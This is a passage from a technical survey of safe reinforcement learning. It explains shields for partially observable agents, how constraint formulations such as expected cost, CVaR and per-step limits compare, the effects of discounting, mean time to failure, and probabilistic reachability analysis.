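*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) also gives an algorithm for approximating the minimum hazard probability to within any chosen margin ε. The algorithm first finds the sets of states in which a single policy is certain to keep the agent safe, whichever state in the set it starts from. A belief that puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on such a set has a hazard probability of at most ε, so the algorithm counts it as safe and stops there. From every other belief, the agent has at least some fixed chance of reaching the hazard, whatever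 it does. Paths that reach neither the hazard nor a belief counted as safe therefore become less likely as they get longer, and the algorithm can ignore the very long ones. If the minimum hazard probability is very close to the designer's risk tolerance, the approximation may not show whether it is within that tolerance.

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) study a weaker safety requirement, under which an agent may enter bad states at first but must, with probability one, avoid them from some point on. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable policy exists if the agent sees the state, but the question is undecidable if the state is hidden. Belly and colleagues show that it becomes decidable, in exponential time, if the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again, as may happen in a system that occasionally resets in a way the agent can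 notice.

### Shields based on the set of possible states

A shield blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, using a model of the environment. Junges and colleagues designed one for agents that cannot see their state. Their shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in and ignores their probabilities. After each action and signal, the new set contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old set and that fits the signal.

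A set of states is "winning" if some policy, given only that the current state is in the set, avoids every hazard and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is winning. The exact transition probabilities don't matter here, because whether the hazard probability can be exactly 0 depends only on which transitions are possible.

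A set may fail to be winning even if each of its states would be safe on its own. If the floor in front of the two doors were dry, an agent that knew where the hazard was could always avoid it. But an agent that has to allow for the hazard being on either side has no safe choice, so the set containing both possibilities is not winning.

On Sheng and colleagues' slippery grid, the robot at one point knows only that it is in the second or third square of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks a move towards the obstacle because a robot in the third square could slide two squares and hit it. It blocks the move even though the robot may be in the second square, too far away to hit the obstacle. Without a shield, the planning algorithm they tested produced a path on which the robot slid twice in a row and hit the obstacle.

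The main difficulty is the number of sets. One of Junges and colleagues' test problems has 816 states but about 7.7 × 10²⁵ possible sets. Their algorithm avoids listing them all by searching for simple policies and building on those it has already found. They illustrate this with a small maze in which three passages lead down from a corridor. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the outer two end in traps. An agent that starts in an outer passage has to go up it and later go down the middle one. The passages look the same from inside, so no policy without memory can do both. The algorithm first finds a policy that works from the corridor, then one that leads up from the outer passages and switches to the first policy.

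This algorithm finished all 12 test problems on a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes per problem, while standard software that works on the sets directly finished only three. The algorithm can miss some winning sets, although Junges and colleagues report that it found all of them in these tests.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) added these shields to learning agents in six types of grid problem. They tested several learning methods, including REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, which they trained for 5,000 episodes. In some runs they removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The table shows the average number of episodes with a safety violation for REINFORCE.

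| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The mathematics guarantees the zero violations, provided that the model includes every transition that can happen. The results for gradually removing the shield are more informative because no proof covers them. They suggest that an agent can learn to avoid most of the violations that the shield prevents, but five violations may still be too many if each one is a crash.

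Carr and colleagues also tested the agent without a shield but with access to the set of possible states. This helped it learn faster but did not make it safe, since the set describes only where the agent may be, not where its next action may lead. When the agent could see the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in every problem, even without a shield. This suggests that most of the difficulty in these problems came from missing information rather than chance.

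A shield of this kind does not steer the agent towards its goal. In a problem where the agent has to escape a faster robot, a shielded agent that moved at random reached the exit only 8 percent of the time. The shield blocked some moves that had a very low probability of collision, and unshielded agents that made those moves were rarely caught.

This strictness is a serious limitation. The shield requires a hazard probability of exactly 0, so it would find no winning set for the moving vehicle with imperfect brakes or for the two doors with a slippery floor. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of collision the same as an even chance, whether the danger comes from a slip or from uncertainty about the state. A later section covers shields that accept a limited risk when the agent sees its state. When the state is hidden, such a shield would need actual beliefs, and the undecidability results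 rule out a method that always gives an exact answer.

Keeping track of every possible state can also take too long, so planning programs for large problems often represent a belief by a random sample of states. Sheng and colleagues warn that the sample may miss an unsafe state. If the agent has a 0.2 chance of being in an unsafe state, ten independent samples will all miss it about 11 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, a thousand samples will all miss it about 37 percent of the time.

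In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce computing time by splitting a problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a shield for each. Each part's model also includes the states just outside it that the agent could reach in one step, so the shield can check whether leaving is safe. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. For a pursuit problem with 10,368 states, this method cut the computing time from 1,510 seconds to 213.

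The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. However, the largest problem of known size that the method solved has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield could handle. Agents with the split shields had no violations but succeeded in 75 percent of runs during learning, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those in the 2022 paper, so they are probably the same measurements, not a second confirmation.

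### Chance as hidden information

The test at the start of this section assumes that the designer has already decided what the state includes. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) shows that this decision can change whether an action's outcome counts as random. A computer simulation of a slippery floor normally uses a random number generator to produce slips. Ng and Jordan instead draw all the random numbers in advance and store them in the state, which changes from s to (s, p₁, p₂, …), where each p is a number between 0 and 1. When the agent takes an action, the simulation uses p₁ to determine the next state s′ and then discards it, leaving (s′, p₂, p₃, …). At the two doors, the agent goes through the door it chose if p₁ is at most 0.9, and through the other if p₁ is higher.

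After the numbers have been drawn, each action has only one possible result. But the agent sees only s, so the probabilities it faces are the same as before. Every MDP can therefore become a POMDP in which nothing happens by chance after the start and all the risk comes from not seeing the stored numbers. Ng and Jordan did this so that they could test every policy on the same sets of stored numbers, and no policy would get luckier draws than another.

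If chance can always become hidden information, the distinction between them may be only bookkeeping. To check, suppose that the agent can also see the stored numbers. This gives four cases at the two doors.

| Does the agent see the hazard? | Does it see the stored number? | Hazard probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

An agent that sees both the hazard's location and the upcoming slip can deliberately choose the dangerous door when it will slip into the other one. Knowing about the slip is useless if the agent does not know where the hazard is.

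For the braking vehicle, seeing the stored numbers does not reduce the minimum hazard probability. Suppose the brakes hold at a given step if the number for that step is at most 0.8. V_min(d) is still 0.2^d, because all d numbers exceed 0.8 with that probability, and the vehicle then goes over the edge even though the numbers were known from the start.

Foresight lets the vehicle go closer to the edge without extra risk. Suppose it starts three steps away and has to stop one step away to deliver its load. Without foresight, it has to continue twice and then brake, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it over the edge. With foresight, it can check whether the brakes will hold at the last position and, if they won't, stop earlier at a position where they will. It still delivers the load with probability 0.8, but its hazard probability falls from 0.2 to 0.008.

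Even at the two doors, the value of foresight depends on what causes the slip. Ng and Jordan point out that many different rules for turning random numbers into outcomes can produce the same transition probabilities. Suppose the floor is dry, but whichever door the agent chooses, a gust of wind blows it through the left door with probability 0.1 and through the right door with probability 0.1. The agent still goes through its chosen door with probability 0.9. However, it cannot avoid the hazard by foreseeing the gust, so its hazard probability stays at 0.1. The MDP is the same in both versions, so the designer cannot use it to determine how much a forecast would be worth.

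A hidden pattern can also look like chance. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, treats limited information and unpredictable outcomes as separate assumptions and gives an example with only one state, which the agent sees completely. One action always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 5 the first n times, then −10 the next n times, and keeps alternating this way. The −10 stands for something the agent should avoid. In the long run, half the second action's results are bad, as with a fair coin. But an agent that could see how many times it had taken that action would know when to stop. If the designer includes this count in the state, the agent no longer sees the whole state, and the problem becomes one of partial observability.

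Ameloot simulated a standard learning algorithm on this task with n = 800, and the algorithm's estimate for the second action kept swinging between good and bad. Ameloot's method permanently rejects an action after one bad result, so it works whether the bad result came from chance or a hidden count. It would be too strict for the braking vehicle, because it would eventually reject both actions at every distance.

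Whether an outcome counts as chance or as missing information depends on what the designer includes in the state and what the agent could find out before it has to act. Some versions of Tetris show the next piece, so the player can plan for what would otherwise be a chance event. In a car, a sensor that measures the grip of the road ahead can similarly remove some of the uncertainty about braking. If a sensor detects wheel slip only after the driver has braked, the warning may come too late to prevent a crash. If no available sensor could give a warning in time, the designer has to treat the outcome as chance and include it in the transition probabilities.

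## What a safety requirement can demand

V_min is the lowest hazard probability an agent can achieve when safety is its only aim. Most agents also have a task, so the designer sets a limit on danger and looks for the highest-reward policy within that limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing such a limit, which fall under the first four types in this table.

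| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d |
| Limit on the hazard probability | P(s_t is a hazard state for some t ≤ H) ≤ p |
| Limit at every step | E[c_t] ≤ w for every t |
| Safety with probability one | P(Σ c_t ≤ Δ) = 1 |
| Limit on the average of the worst outcomes | CVaR_α(Σ c_t) ≤ d |

Here s_t and c_t are the state and the cost at step t, H is the horizon, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all possible outcomes of an episode. The designer chooses the limits d, w and Δ. If the cost is 1 in a hazard state and 0 elsewhere, the undiscounted total cost is the number of steps the agent spends in hazard states.

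### Expected cost and the probability of any visit

The first requirement turns an MDP into a constrained MDP, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its similarity to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Cost adds up over time as reward does, so an algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and maximise the difference with standard methods. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit.

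A limit on average cost makes sense when only the average matters, as with the electricity bill of a large delivery fleet. It is less suitable when each trip must stay within a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A car whose average consumption equals its battery capacity could run out of charge on half its trips. For such cases, the same source lists a limit ε on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold η. If the cost counts visits to a hazard and η is 0, this limits the probability of visiting the hazard. Setting ε to 0 requires safety with probability one.

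Suppose a warehouse robot can take three routes past a wet patch, which it can cross but should avoid. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step on the patch. On route A, it spends one step on the patch in every trip. On route B, it usually stays dry, but on one trip in 20 it gets stuck on the patch for 20 steps. On route C, it gets stuck only once in 100 trips, but for 100 steps.

| Route | Expected steps on the patch | Probability of any contact | Average of the worst 5% of trips | Worst trip |
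|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 100 |

A limit on expected cost cannot distinguish between these routes. If any contact with water ruins the robot's load, route C is 100 times safer than route A. If the robot can tolerate one step in water but not 20, route A is the only good choice.

The probability of ever visiting a hazard state is at most the expected number of steps spent in hazard states, as Wachi and colleagues prove. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of ever visiting a hazard state is at most Σ P(s_t is a hazard state). The number of visits at step t is either 0 or 1, so each term equals the expected number of visits at that step, and the sum is the expected total.

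A designer who wants a hazard probability of at most 0.01 can therefore require at most 0.01 expected visits. Some methods do this because limiting the probability directly is difficult. But the limit on expected visits can be far too strict. It would reject route C, which has a hazard probability of exactly 0.01, because its expected number of visits is 100 times the limit.

### The average of the worst outcomes

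The fourth column of the table shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines it in terms of the value at risk, which is the smallest cost that an episode stays at or below with probability α. CVaR is the average cost in the tail beyond that value, which contains the worst 1 − α of episodes. With α = 0.95, routes B and C both have a value at risk of 0, because at least 95 percent of trips on them involve no contact. Their CVaR is 20 because it averages only the worst 5 percent of trips, which include all those with contact.

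CVaR is an average, so it can hide differences within the tail. If 50 steps in water destroy the robot, route C destroys it once in 100 trips and route B never does, even though both routes have the same CVaR.

When a single entry into a hazard counts as failure, CVaR gives no information beyond the hazard probability. The total cost is either 0 or 1, so CVaR equals the hazard probability divided by 1 − α, capped at 1. With α = 0.95, a CVaR limit of 0.6 is equivalent to a hazard probability limit of 0.03, and hazard probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 both give a CVaR of 1.

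### How discounting hides distant hazards

If entering a hazard ends the episode, the agent can enter at most once, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of entry. A limit on expected cost then works as well as a limit on that probability, provided that an entry costs the same whenever it happens. Constrained MDPs usually discount costs in the same way as rewards, so later entries cost less and this condition fails.

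Suppose a policy leads to a hazard 100 steps from now with probability 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18. The policy meets a limit of 0.2, although the true hazard probability is 0.5. If the hazard were 161 steps away, the policy would meet the limit even if the agent were certain to reach it.

An agent can therefore satisfy a discounted limit by postponing a hazard instead of avoiding it. In the formula Wachi and colleagues use to track the unused part of a cost budget, an agent that has a budget of η and incurs a cost of c has a budget of (η − c)/γ for the next step. Dividing by γ makes an unused budget grow. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.2 grows to just over 1 in 161 steps, which is enough to allow one entry into the hazard.

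*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a calculation of how much discounting can weaken a guarantee. The method replaces a limit δ on the hazard probability with a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps, adjusted for the average discount. Without discounting, any policy that meets the second limit also meets the first. With discounting, the hazard probability in an episode of T + 1 steps may be as high as κδ, where

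κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

With γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7 for 101 steps and about 30 for 500 steps, the episode length in the paper's humanoid robot tests. At that length, a nominal limit of 1 percent guarantees only a hazard probability of at most 30 percent. Dividing the limit by κ restores the original guarantee but may leave the agent with few acceptable policies.

The researchers discounted anyway because it worked better in practice. When they limited the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because each episode gives only one yes-or-no signal about safety. They also smoothed the cost so that it rises as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set. Policies trained this way ran on a real humanoid robot and steered a small drone around obstacles. However, the researchers acknowledge that these experiments did not meet some assumptions behind their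 guarantees.

### Risk limits that make learning oscillate

An undiscounted limit on the hazard probability can also prevent a simple learning algorithm from ever settling on a policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that this can happen when the policy must have no randomness and must stay within the limit in every state where this is possible.

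In one example, a hazard, position 1, position 2 and a goal lie in a row. The agent loses one point per step, so it gains by ending the episode quickly, even in the hazard. At position 1, it chooses left, towards the hazard, or right, and it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. At position 2, it has no choice. It returns to position 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise reaches the goal. The agent enters the hazard with probability 0.89 if it always chooses left and 0.59 if it always chooses right. The limit on this probability is 0.85, so the agent should always choose right.

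The algorithm estimates the risk of each action by assuming that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. While that policy is "right", choosing left has an estimated risk of only 0.82, because the agent would choose right if it came back to position 1. This is within the limit, and left is faster, so the algorithm changes the policy to "left". The estimated risk of left then rises to 0.89, so the algorithm changes the policy back to "right", and the cycle repeats forever.

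Discounting would not prevent this cycle. With a discount factor of 0.95 on the risk, the two estimates for left would be 0.76 and 0.82, and a limit of 0.8 would still cause it. The cycle occurs because the risk of an action depends on later choices, which the algorithm is still changing. The recursion for V_min avoids this problem by always assuming the safest later choices.

Lee and colleagues break the cycle by permanently forbidding an action once its estimated risk exceeds the limit. Poor early estimates could therefore rule out good actions, so their full method starts with the risk of failing in the next step, which does not depend on the policy, and then extends the horizon one step at a time.

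### A limit at every step

A robot holding a glass should let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and being careful at other times does not make up for one mistake. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for a limit on expected cost at every step. If a policy keeps the expected cost of each step at or below w, its expected total cost over steps 0 to H, with discount factor γ, is at most w(1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ). The reverse is not true, because a policy that meets a limit on the total may incur all of that cost in a single step. The per-step limit can also vary over time, like the speed limits along a road.

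However, such a limit can be weak for rare failures. An agent with a 0.001 chance of failing at each step always meets a limit of w = 0.001, even though the chance that it has failed at least once keeps growing.

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter method. A separate constraint for every step would take too much computation, so they limit the expected value of the highest cost in the episode. A counter M stores the highest cost so far and increases by max(c_t − M, 0) at each step. The highest cost is then the sum of these increases, so algorithms designed for sums can handle it.

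They treat this as equivalent to a limit at every step, but the two can differ greatly. If the cost is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, the highest cost in an episode is 1 exactly when the episode reaches the hazard, so its expected value is the probability of reaching the hazard. For the agent that fails with probability 0.001 per step, this probability is 0.63 over 1,000 steps. The method is therefore more useful for single-entry failures than its name suggests, because it limits the undiscounted probability of ever failing.

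### Safety with probability one

Under some requirements, the total cost must stay within a budget Δ with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with requirements of this kind that must hold even during training, for uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) compare a constraint that must hold with probability one with a limit on expected damage. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and right, which ends the episode. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always exactly 5.

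Under a limit of 5 on the expected damage, their best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage and reward are the same as before, but the damage varies widely between episodes. One episode in six has no damage, about one in three has more than 5 units, and about 13 percent have more than 10.

Much of this difference arises because only the first agent keeps a running count of its damage. Its more predictable policy also meets the limit on expected damage and earns the same average reward, so the limit gives an algorithm no reason to prefer that policy.

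An agent with a budget has to know how much of it is left. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget k* with which it can safely take action a in state s:

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)].

As in the test for a V_min of 0, the agent only has to learn which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and every possible transition has a probability of at least μ. Trying each action in each state (1/μ) × ln(2S²A/ε) times is then enough to find, with probability 1 − ε, all the possible transitions. For 100 states, four actions and 99 percent confidence, this is about 1,600 trials of each action in each state if μ is 0.01, and about 16 million if μ is one in a million.

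If entering a hazard even once counts as a failure, the budget is 0 and the hazard probability must be exactly 0, which the moving vehicle can never achieve. If falling over the edge counts as one unit of damage, the vehicle needs a budget of 1 at every distance. A budget of 0 suits systems that have an action that cannot end badly, such as staying parked.

### When failure is certain in the long run

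Suppose an agent can never stop, and even its safest action fails with probability 0.001 at every step. It survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 10,000 steps with probability about 0.00005. Over an infinite horizon, its hazard probability is 1, the same as for an agent that fails ten times as often. By this measure, every action is therefore equally safe, and no policy can meet a risk tolerance below 1.

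Walking robots are a practical example. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) models a walker on ground whose slope changes at random with every step. However slight the changes, the probability that the walker falls tends to 1 over time.

A designer can still compare such agents by using a finite horizon, a random end to the job, or the mean time to failure. The table compares the careful and careless agents when the job has a 1 percent chance of ending before each step.

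| Measure | Careful agent (0.001 per step) | Careless agent (0.01 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard probability, infinite horizon | 1 | 1 |
| Hazard probability over 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Hazard probability before a random end | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Mean time to failure | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |

A finite horizon suits a job of known length, such as a single drone flight. The result can be misleading if the agent still exists after the horizon. A vehicle 101 steps from an edge can drive toward it for 100 steps with a hazard probability of 0 and end up one step away. Where lasting safety is possible, the designer can prevent this by also requiring a low V_min at the end. If the agent repeats the job, the risk tolerance has to cover all the repetitions.

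#### Stopping at the goal

Many tasks end when the agent finishes them, not at a fixed time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) ends the episode when the agent reaches either a goal or a hazard. It requires the probability of reaching the hazard first to be at most p, or P(τ_hazard < τ_goal) ≤ p, where τ_hazard and τ_goal are the times at which the agent first reaches the hazard and the goal. This suits a robot that has to cross a room without hitting anything.

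The paper's argument for a random stopping time is a proof that an agent with no goal will eventually reach the hazard, even if its hazard probability at a given moment is within the limit. The proof assumes that the agent has the same chance of entering the hazard at every step. This is true of the careful agent in the table, but not of the braking vehicle, which stays safe once it has stopped.

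Their method relies on the agent being able to enter the hazard only once. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the episode ends. The hazard probability is then Σ n(s, a) × κ(s, a), where κ(s, a) is now the probability that the action leads directly into the hazard. For example, a vehicle that starts three steps from the edge and always brakes will brake at the last position 0.04 times on average. Each attempt there sends it over the edge with probability 0.2, so the hazard probability is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, as before. The hazard probability and the expected reward are linear in n, so linear programming can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known.

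Mazumdar and colleagues assume that every policy ends the episode within a known maximum number of steps. The braking vehicle meets this assumption, because from distance d it either stops or goes over the edge within d steps. An agent that can wait indefinitely violates the assumption and could satisfy the safety requirement by never moving on, so the designer also has to require that it reach the goal with some minimum probability.

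Discounting has a literal meaning when a job may end at any moment. If the job has a 1 percent chance of ending before each step, it is still going at step 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the figure of 0.18 in the discounting example is the correct probability of reaching the hazard before the job ends. That figure is wrong for a job that is certain to last 100 steps. A discounted limit is reasonable if the discount factor reflects how long the job lasts, but designers often choose the factor to make learning easier.

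#### Mean time to failure

The average number of steps before failure is a natural measure for a machine that should keep going as long as possible. Byl and Tedrake proposed it for walking machines in 2009. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) describes such machines as able to walk for very long periods but "ultimately guaranteed to eventually fall".

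The mean time to failure m is 0 in the failure state. In every other state under a fixed policy,

m(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s) × m(s′).

If the machine's starting state soon stops mattering, a single number, M = 1/(1 − λ), describes the whole system, where λ is the long-run probability of completing another step without failing. Researchers at MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, describe 1 − λ as the rate of a slow leak into failure.

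Talele and Byl used this measure to test a simulated two-legged walker that had learned to walk on flat ground without disturbances. They pushed its torso forwards or backwards with a force of 1,000 newtons for 0.008 seconds. Starting from one state, they simulated every type of push, added any new states that resulted, and repeated this until no more appeared. This gave 28,757 representative states. The walker lasted about 32 steps on average when pushed in 60 percent of its gait cycles, and about 117 when pushed in 20 percent. Without pushes, it seemed never to fall. The same policy can therefore score very well or poorly depending on which disturbances the designer includes.

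The mean number of steps before failure is also a poor measure of the risk of early failure. If the chance of failure is 0.001 at every step, the mean is 1,000 steps, but most agents fail sooner. To have a 99 percent chance of avoiding failure, an agent can run for only ten steps. *How to run on rough terrains* (2018) reports that the number of steps before a simulated runner falls has a long-tailed distribution, so a few long runs can raise the mean well above the typical result.

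Mean time to failure is no use for ranking an agent's options if the agent can reach permanent safety. One step from the edge, the braking vehicle has a 0.8 chance of stopping for good and never failing, so its mean time to failure is infinite, just as it is 100 steps away. The hazard probability, however, differs clearly between the two positions. Mean time to failure suits the walker better, because the walker has no permanently safe state and can only delay its next fall.

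## Computing the states from which safety is likely enough

After choosing a safety requirement, a designer has to find the states from which some policy can meet it. Control engineers call this reachability analysis. They start with a model of the system and a set of safe states, then work backwards to find the allowable starting states. The worst-case version requires the system to stay safe under every disturbance within a fixed range, while the probabilistic version requires it to stay safe with at least a chosen probability.

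### Safety against every disturbance

A system's viability kernel is the set of all states from which some control keeps it safe. When the hazard is a collision, roboticists call the states outside the kernel inevitable collision states. A car too close to a wall to stop is in such a state. If the model includes disturbances, the kernel contains only the states from which some control keeps the system safe against all of them. A collision from a state outside this kernel may not be inevitable, because the disturbances may turn out to be mild.

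The procedure for finding the states with a V_min of 0 also finds the kernel. In each round, it removes from the safe set every state in which, for each action, some disturbance could push the system out of the set.

In a simple example, x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and the lane's edges are at −1 and 1. At each step the steering removes a fifth of the distance and a gust of wind adds w, so x′ = 0.8x + w. The steering rule is fixed, so there are no actions to choose. *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) uses this system as a test case.

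If gusts never exceed 0.2, a vehicle at the edge of the lane moves to at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so every position in the lane is safe forever and the kernel is the whole lane. If the limit is slightly larger, at 0.25, the kernel is empty. The first round of the procedure leaves the positions between −0.94 and 0.94, the second leaves those between −0.86 and 0.86, and the eighth leaves none, because eight strong gusts in the same direction can push the vehicle out of the lane even from the centre.

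Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian noise, in which large values are rare but no value is too large to occur. The kernel is then empty, because from every position a strong enough gust can push the vehicle out whatever the controller does. In Vinod and Oishi's test, w has a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. At each step, the vehicle has about an 8 in a million chance of leaving the lane from the centre, and at least that chance from anywhere else, so over an infinite horizon it leaves with probability one.

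### Safety with a required probability

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability over a finite horizon. Let S_n(x) be the highest probability of staying safe for n more steps from state x that any policy can achieve. With no steps left, S_0(x) is 1 in every safe state. For longer horizons,

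S_n(x) = max over actions a of E[S_(n−1)(x′)]

in every safe state, where E is the average over the possible next states x′. Outside the safe set, S_n is always 0. For a horizon of N steps and a risk tolerance of p, the probabilistic safe set contains every state where S_N(x) is at least 1 − p.

Abate and colleagues show that the same calculation can use hazard probabilities, with a minimum in place of the maximum, and that the two results always add to 1. The hazard version is the recursion for V_min, stopped after N rounds. The safest action may depend on the number of steps left, but *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that the policy needs no randomness and no memory of earlier states.

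For the vehicle in its lane, the first round gives the probability that it is still between −1 and 1 after one gust. From x = 1, the steering brings the vehicle to 0.8, and it stays in the lane unless the gust exceeds 0.2, or about 0.89 standard deviations, so S_1(1) = 0.814. The second round averages S_1 over the positions the vehicle may reach after the first gust, counting positions outside the lane as 0.

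| Starting position | Safe for one step | Safe for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99999 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.772 |

For a vehicle starting at the edge, the probability of staying safe for two steps is well above 0.814², or 0.66, because a vehicle that survives the first gust is usually further from the edge. With a risk tolerance of 10 percent, the safe set runs from about −0.89 to 0.89 for one step and −0.83 to 0.83 for two.

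If the driver could also steer up to 0.1 further in either direction at each step, the recursion would use the best correction for each position. At x = 1, the best correction is the full 0.1 towards the centre, which raises the one-step probability from 0.81 to 0.91.

Abate and colleagues applied the recursion to two rooms that have to stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while it is 6 °C outside. Every ten minutes, the controller chooses to heat one room or neither. A command to switch works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and selects the wrong setting with probability 0.1. The researchers computed safe sets for nine required probabilities from 0.5 to 0.97. The sets shrink as the requirement rises, and they are lopsided because the rooms naturally cool down. The safest action for given temperatures hardly changed over time except in the last few steps, so the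 controller could use the same rule throughout with very little loss of safety.

### Reaching a target safely

Many agents have to reach a target as well as avoid a hazard. *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) treats this as a reach-avoid problem, in which the agent has to reach a target set within the horizon and stay safe until it does. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) gives the recursion. The value is 1 in the target and 0 in the hazard. Everywhere else, it is still the highest achievable average of the next values, but it is now 0 instead of 1 when no steps are left.

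This small change makes a large difference. Suppose the vehicle has to come within 0.1 of the centre of its lane. From x = 0.5 it has a 99.6 percent chance of staying in the lane for one step, but only a 7.7 percent chance of reaching the target in that step.

*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) simplifies the problem by freezing the system as soon as it reaches the target or leaves the safe set. The probability of success is then the probability that the frozen system is in the target at the end. For problems with no deadline, *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves that a fixed policy based only on the current state can achieve the highest probability of success, under some technical conditions and provided that every attempt eventually ends.

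Maximizing the reach-avoid probability does not always minimize the hazard probability, because the recursion assigns 0 to both a crash and a safe but late arrival. Suppose that with one step left, an agent can either wait safely or dash for the target, reaching it with probability 0.01 and otherwise crashing. The recursion selects the dash. A designer who minds crashes more than delays should therefore also calculate the resulting policy's hazard probability.

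### Grids and their alternatives

Position and temperature vary continuously, so a computer cannot calculate S_n separately for every value. The usual remedy is to divide the range into a grid and treat each grid point as one state of a finite MDP. If the transition probabilities change smoothly from state to state, known formulas bound the resulting error. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of dimensions. With a spacing of 0.05, a range from −1 to 1 has 41 points in one dimension, 1,681 in two and nearly five billion in six. Hidden states make the calculation harder still, because a belief about a continuous state is itself a function, as Lesser and Oishi (2014) explain in *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*.

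Kariotoglou and colleagues avoid the grid by approximating the value function with a weighted sum of a few hundred bell-shaped functions. The true value function is the smallest function that is at least as large as the average next value for every state and action, so they use linear programming to find the weights that minimise the sum subject to this lower bound. They enforce the bound only at randomly sampled states and actions.

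They tested the method on a system that had five steps to reach a small target at the centre of a box. The table compares the predicted probability of success with the share of simulated runs in which the resulting policy succeeded. The number of dimensions includes both state and action variables.

| Dimensions | Functions in the sum | Average error in the success probability | Computing time per step of the horizon |
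|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.07 | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 500 | 0.10 | 135 seconds |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 970 seconds |

An average error of 0.22 is far too large for a designer with a risk tolerance of one percent. The method also tends to err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating the probability of success. If the condition held everywhere, the computed function could never be below the true probability. Because the method relies on sampling, even this upper bound is not guaranteed.

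Schmid and Lygeros (2022) compared the two approaches in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* and found the same optimism. Their simulated robot must cross a 50 by 50 metre room to one corner without hitting a wall, and it turns imprecisely before each three-metre move. For 20 steps, a 100 × 100 grid took 90 seconds, while a sum of 20 × 20 functions took 5,355 seconds, so a designer has little reason to give up the grid in two dimensions. They acknowledge that their linear programs are no more efficient than the ordinary recursion.

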